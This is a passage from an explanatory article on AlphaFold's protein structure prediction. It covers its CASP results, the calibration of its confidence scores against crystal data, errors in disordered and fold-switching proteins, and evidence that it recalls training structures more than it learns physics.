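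These counts use the best of the five models for each target, and a biologist without an experimental structure could not tell which one that was. This made little difference, because the models the team ranked first using pLDDT, AlphaFold's own confidence score, averaged 88.0, compared with 88.8 for the best of the five.

The result surprised specialists. In the blog post *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*, AlQuraishi recalled that he had not expected scores above 90 for most targets until the late 2020s.

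DeepMind entered the category that allows human intervention, and its researchers intervened on a few targets where the automatic prediction looked doubtful. One was an RNA polymerase, an enzyme that copies DNA into RNA, with 2,180 residues. The network had trained on pieces of 256 residues, and parts of the longer chain came out unfolded. The researchers predicted the pieces separately and fed them back in as templates. They then retrained the network on pieces of 384 residues, which fixed the problem without manual work. Interventions on three targets raised the average score of the first-choice predictions by 1.14 points over the automatic system in use when each target was released, but by only 0.01 over the automatic system at the end of the round. The final system was therefore about as accurate without human intervention, although DeepMind had improved it during the test.

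### A larger test on later structures

Since 87 domains is a small sample, Jumper and colleagues also tested AlphaFold on structures that the PDB released after April 2018, the cut-off for its training data. They removed near-duplicates, very short and very long chains, and NMR structures, which left 10,795 chains. They then excluded every chain with a close relative in the training data, meaning more than 40% identical sequence over more than 1% of its length. For the remaining 3,144 chains, the median r.m.s.d.₉₅ was 1.46 Å.

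This is worse than the 0.96 Å at CASP, even though, according to *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*, a CASP target is harder on average than a random new PDB entry. The main reason is probably that CASP scored domains one at a time, whereas this test scored whole chains. If AlphaFold predicts two domains perfectly but sets them at the wrong angle to each other, both score perfectly at CASP, but the whole chain has a large r.m.s.d. The later PDB entries were also uncurated, and the test excluded chains with close relatives in the training data.

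The larger test shows that AlphaFold's success didn't depend on the CASP organisers' choice of targets. It is also closer to ordinary use, since biologists usually want the whole chain. But it was not blind in the way CASP is. DeepMind chose the filters and did the scoring, and the structures were already public, so only the cut-off date kept them out of training. The two tests make up for each other's weaknesses, because CASP is small but was run by outsiders.

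### A structure that had resisted the laboratory

In August 2020 the organisers and assessors met online to discuss the surprising predictions of group 427, whose identity they did not yet know. One assessor, Nick Grishin, said the group was either close to solving the folding problem or "they cheated somehow". Lupas and colleagues, who were also assessors, proposed a test that nobody could cheat on. The target, T1100, was a receptor from the membrane of a microbe. They had held X-ray data on it for almost a decade but could not solve its structure because they could not recover the phases.

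Crystallographers can work around missing phases with molecular replacement. A program tries a model of the protein in many orientations and positions within the crystal, calculates how strong each X-ray spot would be, and looks for the placement that best matches the measured strengths. That placement supplies approximate phases. Researchers combine these with the measurements to make a first electron density map, which they use to correct the model. If the model is too inaccurate, no placement stands out and the map is unreadable.

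Lupas and colleagues easily solved the structure using models from group 427, which turned out to be DeepMind. DeepMind's model had a GDT_TS of about 80. Models from the next best groups scored about 55 and had the right overall fold, but too many local errors to serve as templates.

These scores are somewhat circular, because the structure that the assessors compared with AlphaFold's model was solved with the model's help. Model bias could have favoured AlphaFold slightly. But a score of 80 also means that fitting the data moved many atoms away from where AlphaFold had put them. More important, measurements made years earlier, which nobody had been able to interpret, agreed with the prediction well enough to yield a structure.

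Computed models continued to help experimenters in later rounds. In 2024, the assessor for cryo-electron microscopy compared how well experimental and computed models fitted the measured maps, and was able to suggest improvements to three of the experimental structures.

### From the targets to other proteins

CASP14 supports the general claim that, for proteins like its targets, AlphaFold 2 usually predicts the backbone to within about an ångström. Five of the 92 domains scored below 70. If the domains were a random sample, the true share scoring below 70 would probably be between 2% and 12%. The sample was not quite random, since nine of the targets were pieces of the same RNA polymerase.

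The harder problem is deciding which proteins are like the CASP targets. Every target is a protein that some laboratory could purify and measure. Parts of a chain with no fixed shape usually do not show up in an experimental structure, so CASP does not score them. The test therefore provides little evidence of how well AlphaFold handles proteins that never settle into one structure.

Among proteins that do fold, AlphaFold's prediction is most likely to be right for a protein of moderate size with at least a few dozen known relatives and a shape that depends mainly on contacts within its own chain. Jumper and colleagues found AlphaFold much weaker on proteins that owe their shape to contacts with different chains, such as a domain that bridges two parts of a larger complex. Accuracy also depends on size. In the 2024 round, the best model scored below 90 for 21 targets or parts of targets,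 and only three of these came from proteins with fewer than 500 residues. Predictions for proteins that sit in cell membranes, which many people expected to be harder, have been as accurate as those for other proteins, but there have been only 15 such cases in three rounds.

CASP also usually compares a prediction with a single experimental structure, but some proteins have several. LmrP, a bacterial protein that moves substances across the cell membrane, opens alternately to the inside and the outside of the cell. AlphaFold's first five models of it were almost identical. To get the other shape, the AlphaFold team had to cut down the alignment and supply templates that showed it. The experimental structure contained a large molecule that held the protein open to the outside, and the team's third model matched this structure best. A later paper, drawing on measured distances within the protein,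 suggests that the team's first model correctly showed the inward-facing state, for which CASP gave no credit.

Accuracy on natural proteins does not carry over to altered ones. The assessors of CASP's 2024 round noted in their slides that current methods are not sensitive to mutations or to the removal of part of the chain. A high GDT_TS on the normal version of a protein is therefore little help in judging whether a mutation breaks it.

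### "Solved"

DeepMind announced its result in November 2020 as a solution to a 50-year-old grand challenge. At the CASP14 conference, Moult said that the problem was solved for single protein chains. He and the other organisers later wrote more carefully that AlphaFold 2 "largely solved" the problem of computing the structures of single chains (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2025, *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*).

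Part of the case for calling the problem "solved" is that the best scores for single chains rose slightly in 2022 and hardly at all in 2024, even though AlphaFold 3 had come out. Kryshtafovych and colleagues take this to mean that predictions are now about as close to the experimental structures as the errors in those structures allow. They point out that poor predictions keep getting rarer while the best ones no longer improve. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. Most successful groups build on AlphaFold, so a shared limitation of the method could also produce a plateau.

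Lupas and colleagues accept that the problem is solved for most proteins, provided that the protein folds and the program can search the databases of sequences and structures. They dismiss as semantics the objection that a solution requires understanding. But they think the folding problem is larger than the CASP14 task, because a sequence also determines the path the chain takes as it folds, how the protein moves and which molecules it binds. AlphaFold 2 predicts none of these.

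The citation for the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry describes what AlphaFold was tested on more accurately than DeepMind's headline does. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind shared half of the prize "for protein structure prediction", which is the task CASP measures, and the citation makes no claim about how proteins fold. The other half went to David Baker for computational protein design.

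### CASP since 2020

In the 2022 round, CASP15, groups adapted AlphaFold to predict complexes, in which several protein chains fit together, far more accurately than before. Assessors measure how well a model reproduces the contacts between chains with an F1 score, which combines the share of predicted contacts that are real with the share of real contacts that the model predicts. If an interface has 20 contacts and a model predicts 25, of which 18 are real, the shares are 18/25 = 0.72 and 18/20 = 0.9, and the score is 2 × 0.72 × 0.9 / (0.72 + 0.9) = 0.8.

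The best models in CASP16, in 2024, averaged about 0.8 on this measure, slightly more than in 2022, though the targets may have been easier. More than 30% of the targets were still very difficult, and each group got only about a quarter of these right, according to *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16*. Predictions were worst for antibodies bound to their antigens. The two proteins have not evolved together, so their sequences hold no evolutionary clues to how they bind. Predictions of single chains were still successful, with no wrong folds among the targets.

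CASP16 also tested predictions of how small molecules bind to proteins, using four sets of compounds from the drug companies Roche and Idorsia. AlphaFold 3, which the organisers ran for comparison, beat every competing group, with a median error of just over 1 Å. Specialists count anything under 2.5 Å as a success, but Kryshtafovych and colleagues doubt that a chemist choosing the next compound to make would accept more than 1 Å. About half of the predictions met that stricter standard. The proteins were well-known drug targets, many with similar compounds already in the PDB, and other research has found that accuracy drops sharply for new combinations of protein and compound.

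The methods were poor at predicting how strongly the molecules bind. The predicted and measured rankings had a Kendall's τ of 0.42, so the methods put about 71% of pairs of compounds in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. Giving the groups the experimental structures did not improve the predictions.

Deep learning predicted RNA structures no better than older methods did, and nearly all predictions were poor unless a related structure was already known. A likely reason is the shortage of training data, since the PDB released only 116 RNA-only structures in 2024. AlphaFold's accuracy on proteins therefore can't be assumed for other molecules, even though AlphaFold 3 accepts them as input.

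CASP17, in 2026, concentrated on these weak points. In the call for targets, the organisers told laboratories that a protein AlphaFold 3 can already model well is probably not hard enough. Single proteins qualified if they were, for example, unusually large or had few known relatives. Choosing hard targets makes the round better at finding failures, but its average scores will not show how well the methods do on ordinary proteins, and a drop from earlier rounds would not mean the methods had become worse.

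CASP's ties to Google DeepMind raise a question about its independence. According to a message-board post by boboviz (2025), Moult told the news outlet STAT in 2025 that the company would make a one-time gift to keep CASP running for about a year. CASP (2026) also lists Jumper on its scientific advisory board. Neither fact affects the 2020 result, and outside laboratories still supply the experimental structures used to judge predictions, but the gift would mean that the field's main assessment receives money from the developer of its most important method.

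The organisers planned to publish the results on 29 November, the day before the conference in Rome began. A team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin came first in several categories, including single chains, complexes and immune complexes, according to *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, a report by 毛 and 杨 (2026) for the Chinese news agency Xinhua. The team's system, EnsembleFold, runs several prediction programs in parallel and selects among their models. The report gives rankings but no accuracies, so the first place for immune complexes could mean either that the method is now reliable or that it failed less often than the others.

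## How far can a single predicted structure be trusted?

CASP's average scores do not show whether a prediction is right about one part of one protein, such as the pocket where a drug might bind. To judge that, a biologist has to rely on the accuracy estimates that AlphaFold supplies with every structure, and these need checking too.

### What the confidence scores estimate

The main estimate, pLDDT, is a prediction of another score, the local distance difference test (lDDT). lDDT compares a predicted structure with an experimental one without overlaying the two. For each residue, a program finds every other residue whose alpha carbon lies within 15 Å in the experimental structure. It works out what percentage of these distances the prediction reproduces to within 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 Å, and averages the four percentages, as *Emerging frontiers in protein structure prediction following the AlphaFold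 revolution* (2025) explains:

lDDT = [F(0.5) + F(1) + F(2) + F(4)] / 4

Suppose a residue has 40 such neighbours, and the prediction gets 24 of the distances right to within 0.5 Å, 32 to within 1 Å, 36 to within 2 Å and all 40 to within 4 Å. The percentages are 60, 80, 90 and 100, so the residue scores their average, 82.5.

During training, the experimental structure is available, so the training program can compute the true lDDT of every residue in AlphaFold's latest prediction. According to *Characterizing the fragmentation of AlphaFold predictions* (2026), a small extra network learns to predict this value from the 384 numbers that AlphaFold holds for each residue. After training, the small network runs on proteins whose structures nobody has measured, and its output is the pLDDT.

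*Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues, 2021) explains how to interpret AlphaFold's confidence scores. Above 90, the backbone is usually accurate and about 80% of side chains point the right way. Above 70, the backbone is generally right. Long stretches below 50 are best read as a prediction that the chain has no fixed shape there.

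Because lDDT only compares distances between atoms up to 15 Å apart, pLDDT can be high throughout a protein whose two halves sit at the wrong angle to each other. AlphaFold estimates this kind of error separately, as the predicted aligned error (PAE). For residues i and j, the PAE is the expected error in the position of j, in ångströms, when the predicted and experimental structures are aligned on residue i. This is the same kind of error as dᵢⱼ in AlphaFold's training loss, and the network estimates it from the pair table. A protein of 200 residues has 40,000 such values, which software usually draws as a square map. If the PAE is about 2 Å within residues 1–100 and within residues 101–200, but 20 Å between the two groups, each half is probably right, but their arrangement is little better than a guess.

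AlphaFold 3 gives a pLDDT for every atom, and its PAE also covers the relative positions of different molecules. Abramson and colleagues had to change how the network learns these estimates, because a diffusion model trains on single steps of noise removal and so produces no finished structure to score. During training, they had the program generate a complete structure in a few coarse steps, compared it with the experimental one, and trained the confidence scores on the errors.

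### Right on average

Jumper and colleagues compared pLDDT with the true lDDT for the 10,795 later PDB chains in their large test. The best-fitting straight line was

lDDT = 0.997 × pLDDT − 1.17

A chain with a pLDDT of 90 has an expected accuracy of 0.997 × 90 − 1.17 = 88.6, and one with a pLDDT of 70 has an expected accuracy of 68.6. A perfectly calibrated score would give 90 and 70, so AlphaFold overestimates its accuracy by only about 1.4 points on average.

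Individual chains scatter around this line. The correlation between pLDDT and the true score is r = 0.76, so a chain's typical distance from the line is √(1 − 0.76²) = 0.65 times the overall spread of the true scores. Knowing a chain's pLDDT therefore removes only about a third of the uncertainty about its true score. For single residues, the correlation is slightly lower, at 0.73, in a test by Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues on 2.8 million residues. Like CASP, both tests covered only proteins whose structures laboratories could measure, and the calibration may be worse for other proteins.

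Even when a confidence score is well calibrated, a large enough collection can contain a very large number of errors. The public AlphaFold Database reached 214 million structures in 2022, according to *AlphaFold two years on*, a review by three Google DeepMind researchers (Kovalevskiy, Mateos-Garcia and Tunyasuvunakool, 2024). If only 1% of these had a badly wrong shape, more than 2 million entries would be wrong, and the score's overall calibration would hardly change.

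Searching such a collection makes the problem worse. If one protein in 1,000 had some unusual feature, and predictions showed it by mistake in one in 100, a search of a million proteins would find about 1,000 real cases and 10,000 false ones, so about ten out of eleven hits would be wrong. A biologist who picks a protein because its predicted structure looks surprising therefore has more reason for doubt than the average error rate suggests.

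### Predictions against crystal data

The calibration line compares predictions with the models that laboratories deposited, which also contain errors. Some specialists had argued that AlphaFold might be right where the two disagree. Terwilliger and colleagues tested this against the original X-ray data.

Researchers took all 215 unique protein structures that entered the PDB in a six-month period and had been solved by one method (a sign that the protein was fairly difficult). They solved these structures again automatically, without using the deposited models. AlphaFold predictions supplied the first approximate phases, and a program repeatedly rebuilt the model to fit the data. They kept the 102 best electron density maps. Any model bias in these maps would have favoured AlphaFold.

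The deposited models nevertheless fitted much better. The researchers measured fit by the correlation between the density calculated from a model and the density in the map, where 1 is a perfect match. It averaged 0.86 for the deposited models and 0.56 for the predictions. Some predictions were excellent, including one with a correlation of 0.72 and a backbone within 0.5 Å of the deposited model. Another prediction had a correlation of only 0.44, and a stretch of its chain lay entirely outside the density, although its pLDDT there was above 90.

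Many predictions were also slightly bent. Distances between nearby atoms were accurate to within about 0.1 Å, but for atoms about 50 Å apart the typical error was 0.7 Å. Smoothly warping each prediction to remove this long-range distortion raised the average correlation with the map from 0.56 to 0.67, still far short of 0.86.

Some disagreement is normal, because a protein's shape depends a little on how its copies pack in the crystal. To see how much, the researchers compared 926 pairs of high-resolution structures in which the same protein had formed two different crystals. They then worked out how far each alpha carbon in the predictions was from its position in the deposited model:

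| | Median error | More than 2 Å off |
|---|---|---|
| pLDDT above 90 | 0.6 Å | 10% |
| pLDDT 80–90 | 1.1 Å | 22% |
| pLDDT 70–80 | 1.5 Å | 33% |
| pLDDT below 70 | 3.5 Å | 77% |
| Same protein, two crystals | 0.3 Å | 5% |

Even AlphaFold's most confident residues were thus typically twice as far from their positions in the experimental structure as those in a second crystal of the same protein would be. AlphaFold gave a pLDDT above 90 to about 4 million residues in human proteins. If the 10% rate applies to them, about 400,000 are more than 2 Å out of place.

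Not all of this error counts against pLDDT, which does not estimate the positions of domains relative to each other. The researchers overlaid whole chains before measuring, so misplaced domains added to the errors. After warping, the median backbone difference was 0.4 Å for both the predictions and the pairs of crystals. Most of the excess backbone error therefore comes from bending and misplaced domains.

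To test the side chains separately from the backbone, Terwilliger and colleagues attached each predicted side chain to the experimental backbone. Among residues with a pLDDT of at least 70, 20% of the side chains had a clearly different position from the deposited model, and 7% were incompatible with the X-ray data. For the pairs of crystals, the figures were 6% and 2%. The researchers also checked 733 residues that the original papers had singled out, many of them for their role in the protein's function. Again 7% were incompatible, so AlphaFold was no more reliable for these residues than for the rest.

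The sample probably makes AlphaFold look more accurate than it is, because 86% of its residues had a pLDDT above 90, compared with 36% in human proteins. But the comparison is also unfair to AlphaFold, because the paired crystals were all high-resolution structures and AlphaFold predicted each chain on its own. In one case, two copies of a protein had swapped domains with each other, and AlphaFold predicted a single compact chain.

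Terwilliger and colleagues concluded that predictions are best treated as "exceptionally useful hypotheses" and that experiments are needed to confirm the details. They had put it more bluntly in the subtitle of the preprint, "great hypotheses but no match for experiment" (Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues, 2022).

The review by Kovalevskiy and colleagues is the closest thing to a reply from DeepMind. It reports the study's figures without disputing them and stresses that errors rise as confidence falls. It also cites evidence from proteins outside crystals. In cross-linking experiments, a chemical links residues that lie close together inside a cell, and researchers identify the linked pairs. High-confidence predictions for human proteins with no experimental structure were consistent with 92% of these links, while experimental structures of other proteins were consistent with 89–99%.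 Among 904 human proteins with NMR structures, the prediction was significantly better than the NMR structure in 30% of cases and significantly worse in 2%.

These results are compatible with those of Terwilliger and colleagues. A cross-link shows only that two residues are within reach of the linking chemical, so it can confirm a fold but cannot reveal a side chain that points the wrong way. NMR structures also tend to be less precise than good crystal structures, so it is easier for a prediction to outperform them.

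Whether the errors matter depends on the use. Distantly related proteins often differ by 2–3 Å, so an error of about 1 Å hardly affects a comparison between them, but it can spoil a prediction of how a drug fits into a pocket. Paul Adams, a co-author of the crystal study, told Berkeley Lab that "there is no substitute for experimental data" in this kind of drug design. Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues used software to fit a known inhibitor into a predicted pocket of DGAT2, an enzyme that helps the body make fat. The pocket had a median pLDDT of 93.7. The inhibitor made plausible contacts there, while a compound that should not bind did not. The team too called its findings hypotheses that experiments would have to confirm.

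### What a prediction leaves out

AlphaFold 2 leaves out everything a protein binds and the chemical groups the cell adds after building the chain. Its prediction can still reflect these missing parts. For one CASP14 target, it accurately placed the side chains around a zinc ion that it doesn't predict. Zinc-binding proteins usually appear in the PDB with the zinc in place, so the network has presumably learned the shape that goes with it. The prediction could mislead a biologist who wants to know the protein's shape without zinc.

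Missing partner chains cause more trouble, because AlphaFold 2 is weak on chains whose shape depends on other chains. In one complex described by Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues, AlphaFold predicted the compact part of a chain well, but the long arm that binds the rest of the complex had a low pLDDT and was wrong apart from some local coils.

AlphaFold 3 fills some of these gaps, including many of the chemical modifications, but it is less accurate on the added parts than on proteins. For example, cells attach sugars to many proteins, and AlphaFold 3 placed 46% of single sugars and 42% of longer chains correctly, which Abramson and colleagues defined as within 2 Å of the experimental position. In a standard test on small molecules, 4.4% of its predictions had part of the molecule in its mirror-image form, even though the input specified the right one.

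Supplying the right partners does not guarantee the right shape either. Cereblon, a protein that several cancer drugs target, is open when nothing is bound to it and closes around a drug. AlphaFold 3 predicted the closed shape both with the drug and without it, in all ten samples that Abramson and colleagues show. The developers also warn that samples from different random seeds do not approximate the range of shapes a protein takes in solution. A set of near-identical predictions is therefore no evidence that the protein has only one shape. Researchers can sometimes get another shape by giving the program only part of the alignment, as DeepMind did for LmrP at CASP14, but they need other reasons to believe the result.

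### Regions with no fixed shape

Many stretches of protein have no single correct structure. Biologists call them intrinsically disordered because they keep changing shape, and many settle only when they bind something. Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues cite an estimate that between 37% and 50% of the residues in human proteins are disordered.

The loose ribbons that AlphaFold 2 draws for these regions have a low pLDDT. Nobody designed the score to detect disorder, but it does so well. In a test on 178,124 residues, pLDDT had an AUC of 0.897, matching the best specialised programs then available. This AUC means that a randomly chosen disordered residue had a lower pLDDT than a randomly chosen ordered one about 90% of the time.

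However, a region may also score low because it has a fixed shape that AlphaFold failed to find, or one that appears only in a complex. The score can't separate these cases from disorder, so a ribbon is a good reason to suspect disorder but doesn't establish it. Even if the region is disordered, the ribbon doesn't show its actual form, because a disordered chain passes through many shapes.

### Invented order in AlphaFold 3

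Abramson and colleagues explain that AlphaFold 3 can hallucinate order in disordered regions because a diffusion model produces crisp local detail even when the atoms' positions are uncertain. The training data probably make this worse, since the PDB contains few positions for disordered atoms and nearly all the structure the network trains on is ordered.

The developers' main remedy was cross-distillation, in which one network trains on the predictions of another. They trained AlphaFold 3 on ribbons from an AlphaFold 2 model, which greatly reduced the hallucination, according to Abramson and colleagues. AlphaFold 3 learned to draw disordered regions as ribbons, which are inaccurate but already familiar to specialists as a warning.

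The program also chooses among candidates. A typical run generates 25 structures, from five random seeds with five samples each, and ranks them by a formula that *Confidence metrics*, a guide to the software, gives as

score = 0.8 × ipTM + 0.2 × pTM + 0.5 × disorder − 100 × clash

- pTM is the network's estimate of the TM-score of the whole structure, from 0 to 1.
- ipTM is a similar estimate for how the different molecules fit together.
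- disorder is the fraction of the structure that looks disordered, judged by how exposed it is to the surrounding water.
- clash is 1 if a substantial number of atoms overlap, and 0 otherwise.

In a sample output from EMBL-EBI, the European institute that hosts the AlphaFold Database, ipTM and pTM are both 0.91, the disordered fraction is 0.18 and there is no clash. The score is 0.728 + 0.182 + 0.09 = 1.0. A candidate with the same ipTM and pTM, but with most of the disordered regions predicted as helices and a disordered fraction of only 0.02, would score 0.92 and rank lower. The formula is useful only for comparing candidates for the same input. A high score does not mean that the structure is right, and if all 25 candidates contain the same false helix, ranking them can't remove it.

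EMBL-EBI's *What AlphaFold 3 struggles with* describes invented regions as quite rare and says they usually have a confidence score (pLDDT) well below 50. But they can look like ordinary helices, so a reader who views the structure without colouring it by confidence may take them for real.

In *Hallucinations in AlphaFold 3 for Intrinsically Disordered Proteins*, Gopalan and Narayanan (2025) ran AlphaFold 3 on 72 proteins from DisProt, a database of experimentally confirmed disorder, and counted a residue as ordered if its pLDDT was above 70. The predictions disagreed with DisProt for 32% of residues. They classed 22% of all residues as hallucinations and attributed the other 10% to AlphaFold 3 predicting a shape that the protein takes only under particular conditions.

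The 22% includes ordered residues with a low pLDDT, where AlphaFold 3 was too cautious and invented nothing, so it does not measure how often the program invents structure. For 45 of the 72 proteins, DisProt had no information on whether the disordered parts can fold, so a confident prediction of their folded state counted as a hallucination. The researchers also chose proteins with especially large disordered regions. Still, AlphaFold 3 confidently predicted order in some regions with experimental evidence of disorder, so a high pLDDT does not rule out invented structure.

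One of their follow-up tests supports the explanation that AlphaFold 3 often predicts the bound shape. They reran 17 of the proteins with molecules those proteins normally bind, and 89% of the residues stayed in the same class, ordered or disordered. Since these proteins are known to change shape, binding probably does affect them, which suggests that AlphaFold 3 had already been predicting something like the bound form without the partner, as it did for cereblon.

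A second group's preprint, *AlphaFold3 and Intrinsically Disordered Proteins* (2025), is more favourable on single chains, rating AlphaFold 3 as reliable for disorder in them but unpredictable for complexes of several. For proteins that become ordered on binding, AlphaFold 3 correctly predicted the final folded state, according to the preprint's abstract on PREreview. Different random seeds led to identical structures whether these were right or wrong, so agreement between runs is not a sign of accuracy.

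Researchers disagree about how to fix this problem. That study attributes it to bias in the training data and recommends more examples of disorder and methods that sample many shapes. *The Disordome Paradigm* (2026) attributes it mainly to describing a constantly changing molecule with a single structure. The identical results from different seeds favour the first explanation, at least for AlphaFold 3. Its diffusion module can produce many different shapes for one protein, but training on the PDB has done little to encourage this.

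## Has AlphaFold learned the physics of proteins, or does it recall known structures?

AlphaFold 3 often draws the same shape for a protein whichever random seed it starts from, even when the real molecule has several. A program that had learned the physics of proteins should do better. Physics assigns every arrangement of the atoms a free energy, and a protein spends more of its time in arrangements where this energy is low. For two states A and B,

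time in A / time in B = exp[ (G_B − G_A) / RT ]

where G is the free energy of a state, R is the gas constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature, a gap of 1.4 kilocalories per mole makes one state about ten times as common as the other.

If AlphaFold's weights contain a good approximation to this energy, the program should work on proteins unlike any in its training data. Its prediction should change when an alteration to the molecule removes the forces holding it together, and the program should find both shapes of a protein that has two. If the weights mostly store known structures, which researchers call memorisation or recall, accuracy should be high for proteins similar to the training data and fall as the similarity decreases.

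### The structure and the route to it

Protein folding involves both the final structure of a chain and the route it takes to get there. AlphaFold predicts only the structure. It was trained on finished structures, and its loss has no term for the route. Its calculation passes through intermediate structures, but these are not stages of folding, because the calculation starts with all the residues at one point, which no real chain does.

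Some researchers have suggested that predictions matching no known structure may show intermediates, the short-lived shapes between stable ones. *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization* (Chakravarty, Schafer and colleagues, 2024) checked this for two bacterial proteins. For RfaH, AlphaFold confidently predicted a mixed structure with strands of a sheet where the intermediate seen in experiments tends to form a helix. For PimA, NMR experiments had revealed two stable shapes and two intermediates. Among about 1,400 predictions, 47% resembled one stable shape, 0.2% resembled the other, and none resembled either intermediate.

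### Scoring structures without an alignment

The best evidence that AlphaFold learned something general is its high accuracy at CASP14 on targets with no detectable relative of known structure, where it could not have copied whole folds from the PDB. But this doesn't show that it learned physics, because turning the covariation in an alignment of related sequences into a shape takes geometry rather than knowledge of forces.

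To distinguish learned physics from recall, Roney and Ovchinnikov (2022), in *State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold*, ran AlphaFold without the alignment. Older programs such as Rosetta predict a structure by searching for the arrangement with the lowest energy. This is difficult because the energy function has to be accurate and the number of possible arrangements is astronomical. Roney and Ovchinnikov proposed that AlphaFold had learned a good scoring function and needed the alignment only for the search. On this view, the alignment identifies roughly the right region of possible structures, and the later layers move from there toward structures that score better.

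They tested this on 133 proteins of known structure, each with thousands of computer-generated candidate structures, or decoys, of varying quality. They gave AlphaFold the protein's sequence and no alignment, and put one decoy in the slot meant for templates. They also replaced the decoy's own sequence with blanks and removed nearly all of its side chains, because AlphaFold was overconfident when the decoy's sequence closely matched the target's. AlphaFold then produced a structure and its usual confidence scores, from which the researchers calculated

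score = pLDDT × pTM × TM-score(decoy, output)

The last term lowers the score if AlphaFold's output differs from the decoy, since the confidence scores describe the output rather than the decoy. With pLDDT written as a fraction, a decoy with values of 0.85, 0.80 and 0.95 scores 0.65, and one with 0.60, 0.50 and 0.70 scores 0.21. Calculating the score doesn't require the experimental structure.

The researchers then compared the ranking of the decoys with their true accuracy, using a rank correlation that equals 1 when two orderings are identical. AlphaFold averaged 0.925, compared with 0.831 for DeepAccNet, a network built for this task, and 0.760 for Rosetta's energy function. Although AlphaFold ranked the decoys well, its own predictions were poor when it received neither an alignment nor a template, with an average TM-score of 0.408.

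AlphaFold may have relied partly on recall of the 133 proteins, so Roney and Ovchinnikov repeated the test on the CASP14 targets, whose structures were new to the network. AlphaFold picked better models than any of the ranking methods entered in CASP14. They also linked two copies of AlphaFold, one to generate candidates and the other to score them, which substantially improved predictions made without an alignment for 50 of 123 proteins.

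"Energy" here means a function that is best near the true structure, not a literal free energy. The test shows that AlphaFold can assess whether a sequence suits a backbone. But nearly all the decoys were wrong to some degree, so the test does not show whether AlphaFold can choose between two shapes that a protein really takes.

### Proteins with two folds

Fold-switching proteins allow that test. In these proteins, part of the chain changes from one regular structure to another, for example from helices to a sheet, usually when the protein binds something or its surroundings change. Chakravarty and colleagues collected 92 such proteins with experimental structures of both folds, nearly all of them probably in the training data. They counted a method as successful on a protein only if it produced both folds, and they judged this on the part of the chain that switches.

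| Method | Both folds found, out of 92 |
|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2, standard settings | 11 |
| AlphaFold 2, version for complexes | 12 |
| SPEACH_AF, which masks parts of the alignment | 7 |
| AF-cluster, which splits the alignment into groups | 18 |
| AlphaFold 3 | 7 |
| All methods combined | 32 |

Predicting both folds for even 32 proteins took more than 280,000 predictions. Missing information doesn't explain most of the failures. An earlier analysis had found covariation for both folds in the alignments of 56 of the proteins, but the AlphaFold 2 methods still missed one fold in 35 of these. Selecting predictions by confidence made the results worse. About 30% of all AF-cluster predictions matched neither fold, compared with nearly 70% of the most confident ones.

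The researchers also applied Roney and Ovchinnikov's ranking method to 76 of the pairs, to see whether AlphaFold would score the more stable fold higher. It did so half the time, no better than chance. The stability labels were rough, since the team mostly inferred them from the literature or from whether a fold had a binding partner. But a function that tracked free energy should still have beaten chance.

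The clearest sign of recall comes from the protein RfaH. Its end section forms helices when attached to the rest of the resting protein, and a sheet when the protein is active. In the laboratory, the end section on its own forms a sheet. Chakravarty and colleagues gave AlphaFold the sequence of this section alone, without an alignment and with a single pass through the network, and all 25 predicted structures were bundles of helices. There was no alignment to suggest helices, and the physics favours the sheet, but the PDB contains the helical form as part of the whole protein.

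The methods found the second fold of only one of seven proteins outside the training data, after about 280,000 more predictions. That protein was the closest relative of an RfaH protein from the training data. Seven proteins are a small sample, and researchers have measured the structure of one of them, BCCIPα, only in complex with a partner. AlphaFold gave BCCIPα the shape of a sister protein that shares 80% of its sequence. BCCIPα may or may not adopt that shape when alone.

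Schafer and Porter (2024) examined the same explanation on eight fold-switching proteins, using CFold, a version of the network trained on fewer structures. In *AlphaFold2's training set powers its predictions of fold-switched conformations*, they too attribute AlphaFold 2's successes to its training set.

### Binding sites that should no longer bind

Another way to test whether a model has learned physics is to disrupt a molecule on purpose. In *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) did this with AlphaFold 3, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1. These are co-folding models, which predict the structure of a protein together with the molecules bound to it. The main test case was CDK2, an enzyme that binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. Positively charged residues in CDK2's pocket hold ATP's negatively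 charged phosphate groups in place.

The researchers altered the 11 residues whose side chains touch ATP. In one version they changed all of them to glycine, which has almost no side chain, so the pocket lost the side chains that held ATP in place. In another they used phenylalanine, which is bulky and oily and should fill the pocket. In the last they replaced each residue with one very different in size and polarity.

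All four programs placed ATP correctly in the normal protein and left it in the same place after the change to glycine. With phenylalanine in the pocket, two programs left ATP entirely inside, and the other two moved it but kept it close by. Some predicted structures had overlapping atoms, which is physically impossible. Results were similar for MEK1 with a drug-like inhibitor, a structure that none of the programs had trained on. Three programs kept the inhibitor in almost the same position however the researchers changed the pocket.

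The team then ran AlphaFold 3 on 285 more complexes. After each kind of alteration, it kept more than half of the ligands (bound molecules) that it had placed correctly in the normal protein in the same position. Such errors were common even among predictions with a confidence above 80, where AlphaFold 3 put 42–52% of ligands in the experimental position when the pocket was disrupted, compared with 78% when it was normal.

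Masters and colleagues checked their expectations with simulations that calculate the forces between atoms and estimate how often a ligand is bound. ATP was bound to normal CDK2 61% of the time. With phenylalanine or the dissimilar residues, it was bound 0% of the time, so the programs' predictions for those tests were wrong. With glycine, it was still bound 42% of the time because it keeps some contacts with the backbone, so the programs' prediction for that test was not clearly a mistake.

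A similar problem affects a test in which the researchers added methyl groups to a sugar one at a time to weaken its binding. Chai-1 moved the sugar out of its pocket after the first methyl group, and the team counted this as correct. But in the simulation, the sugar with one methyl group was still bound 81% of the time, and binding became rare only after a second was added.

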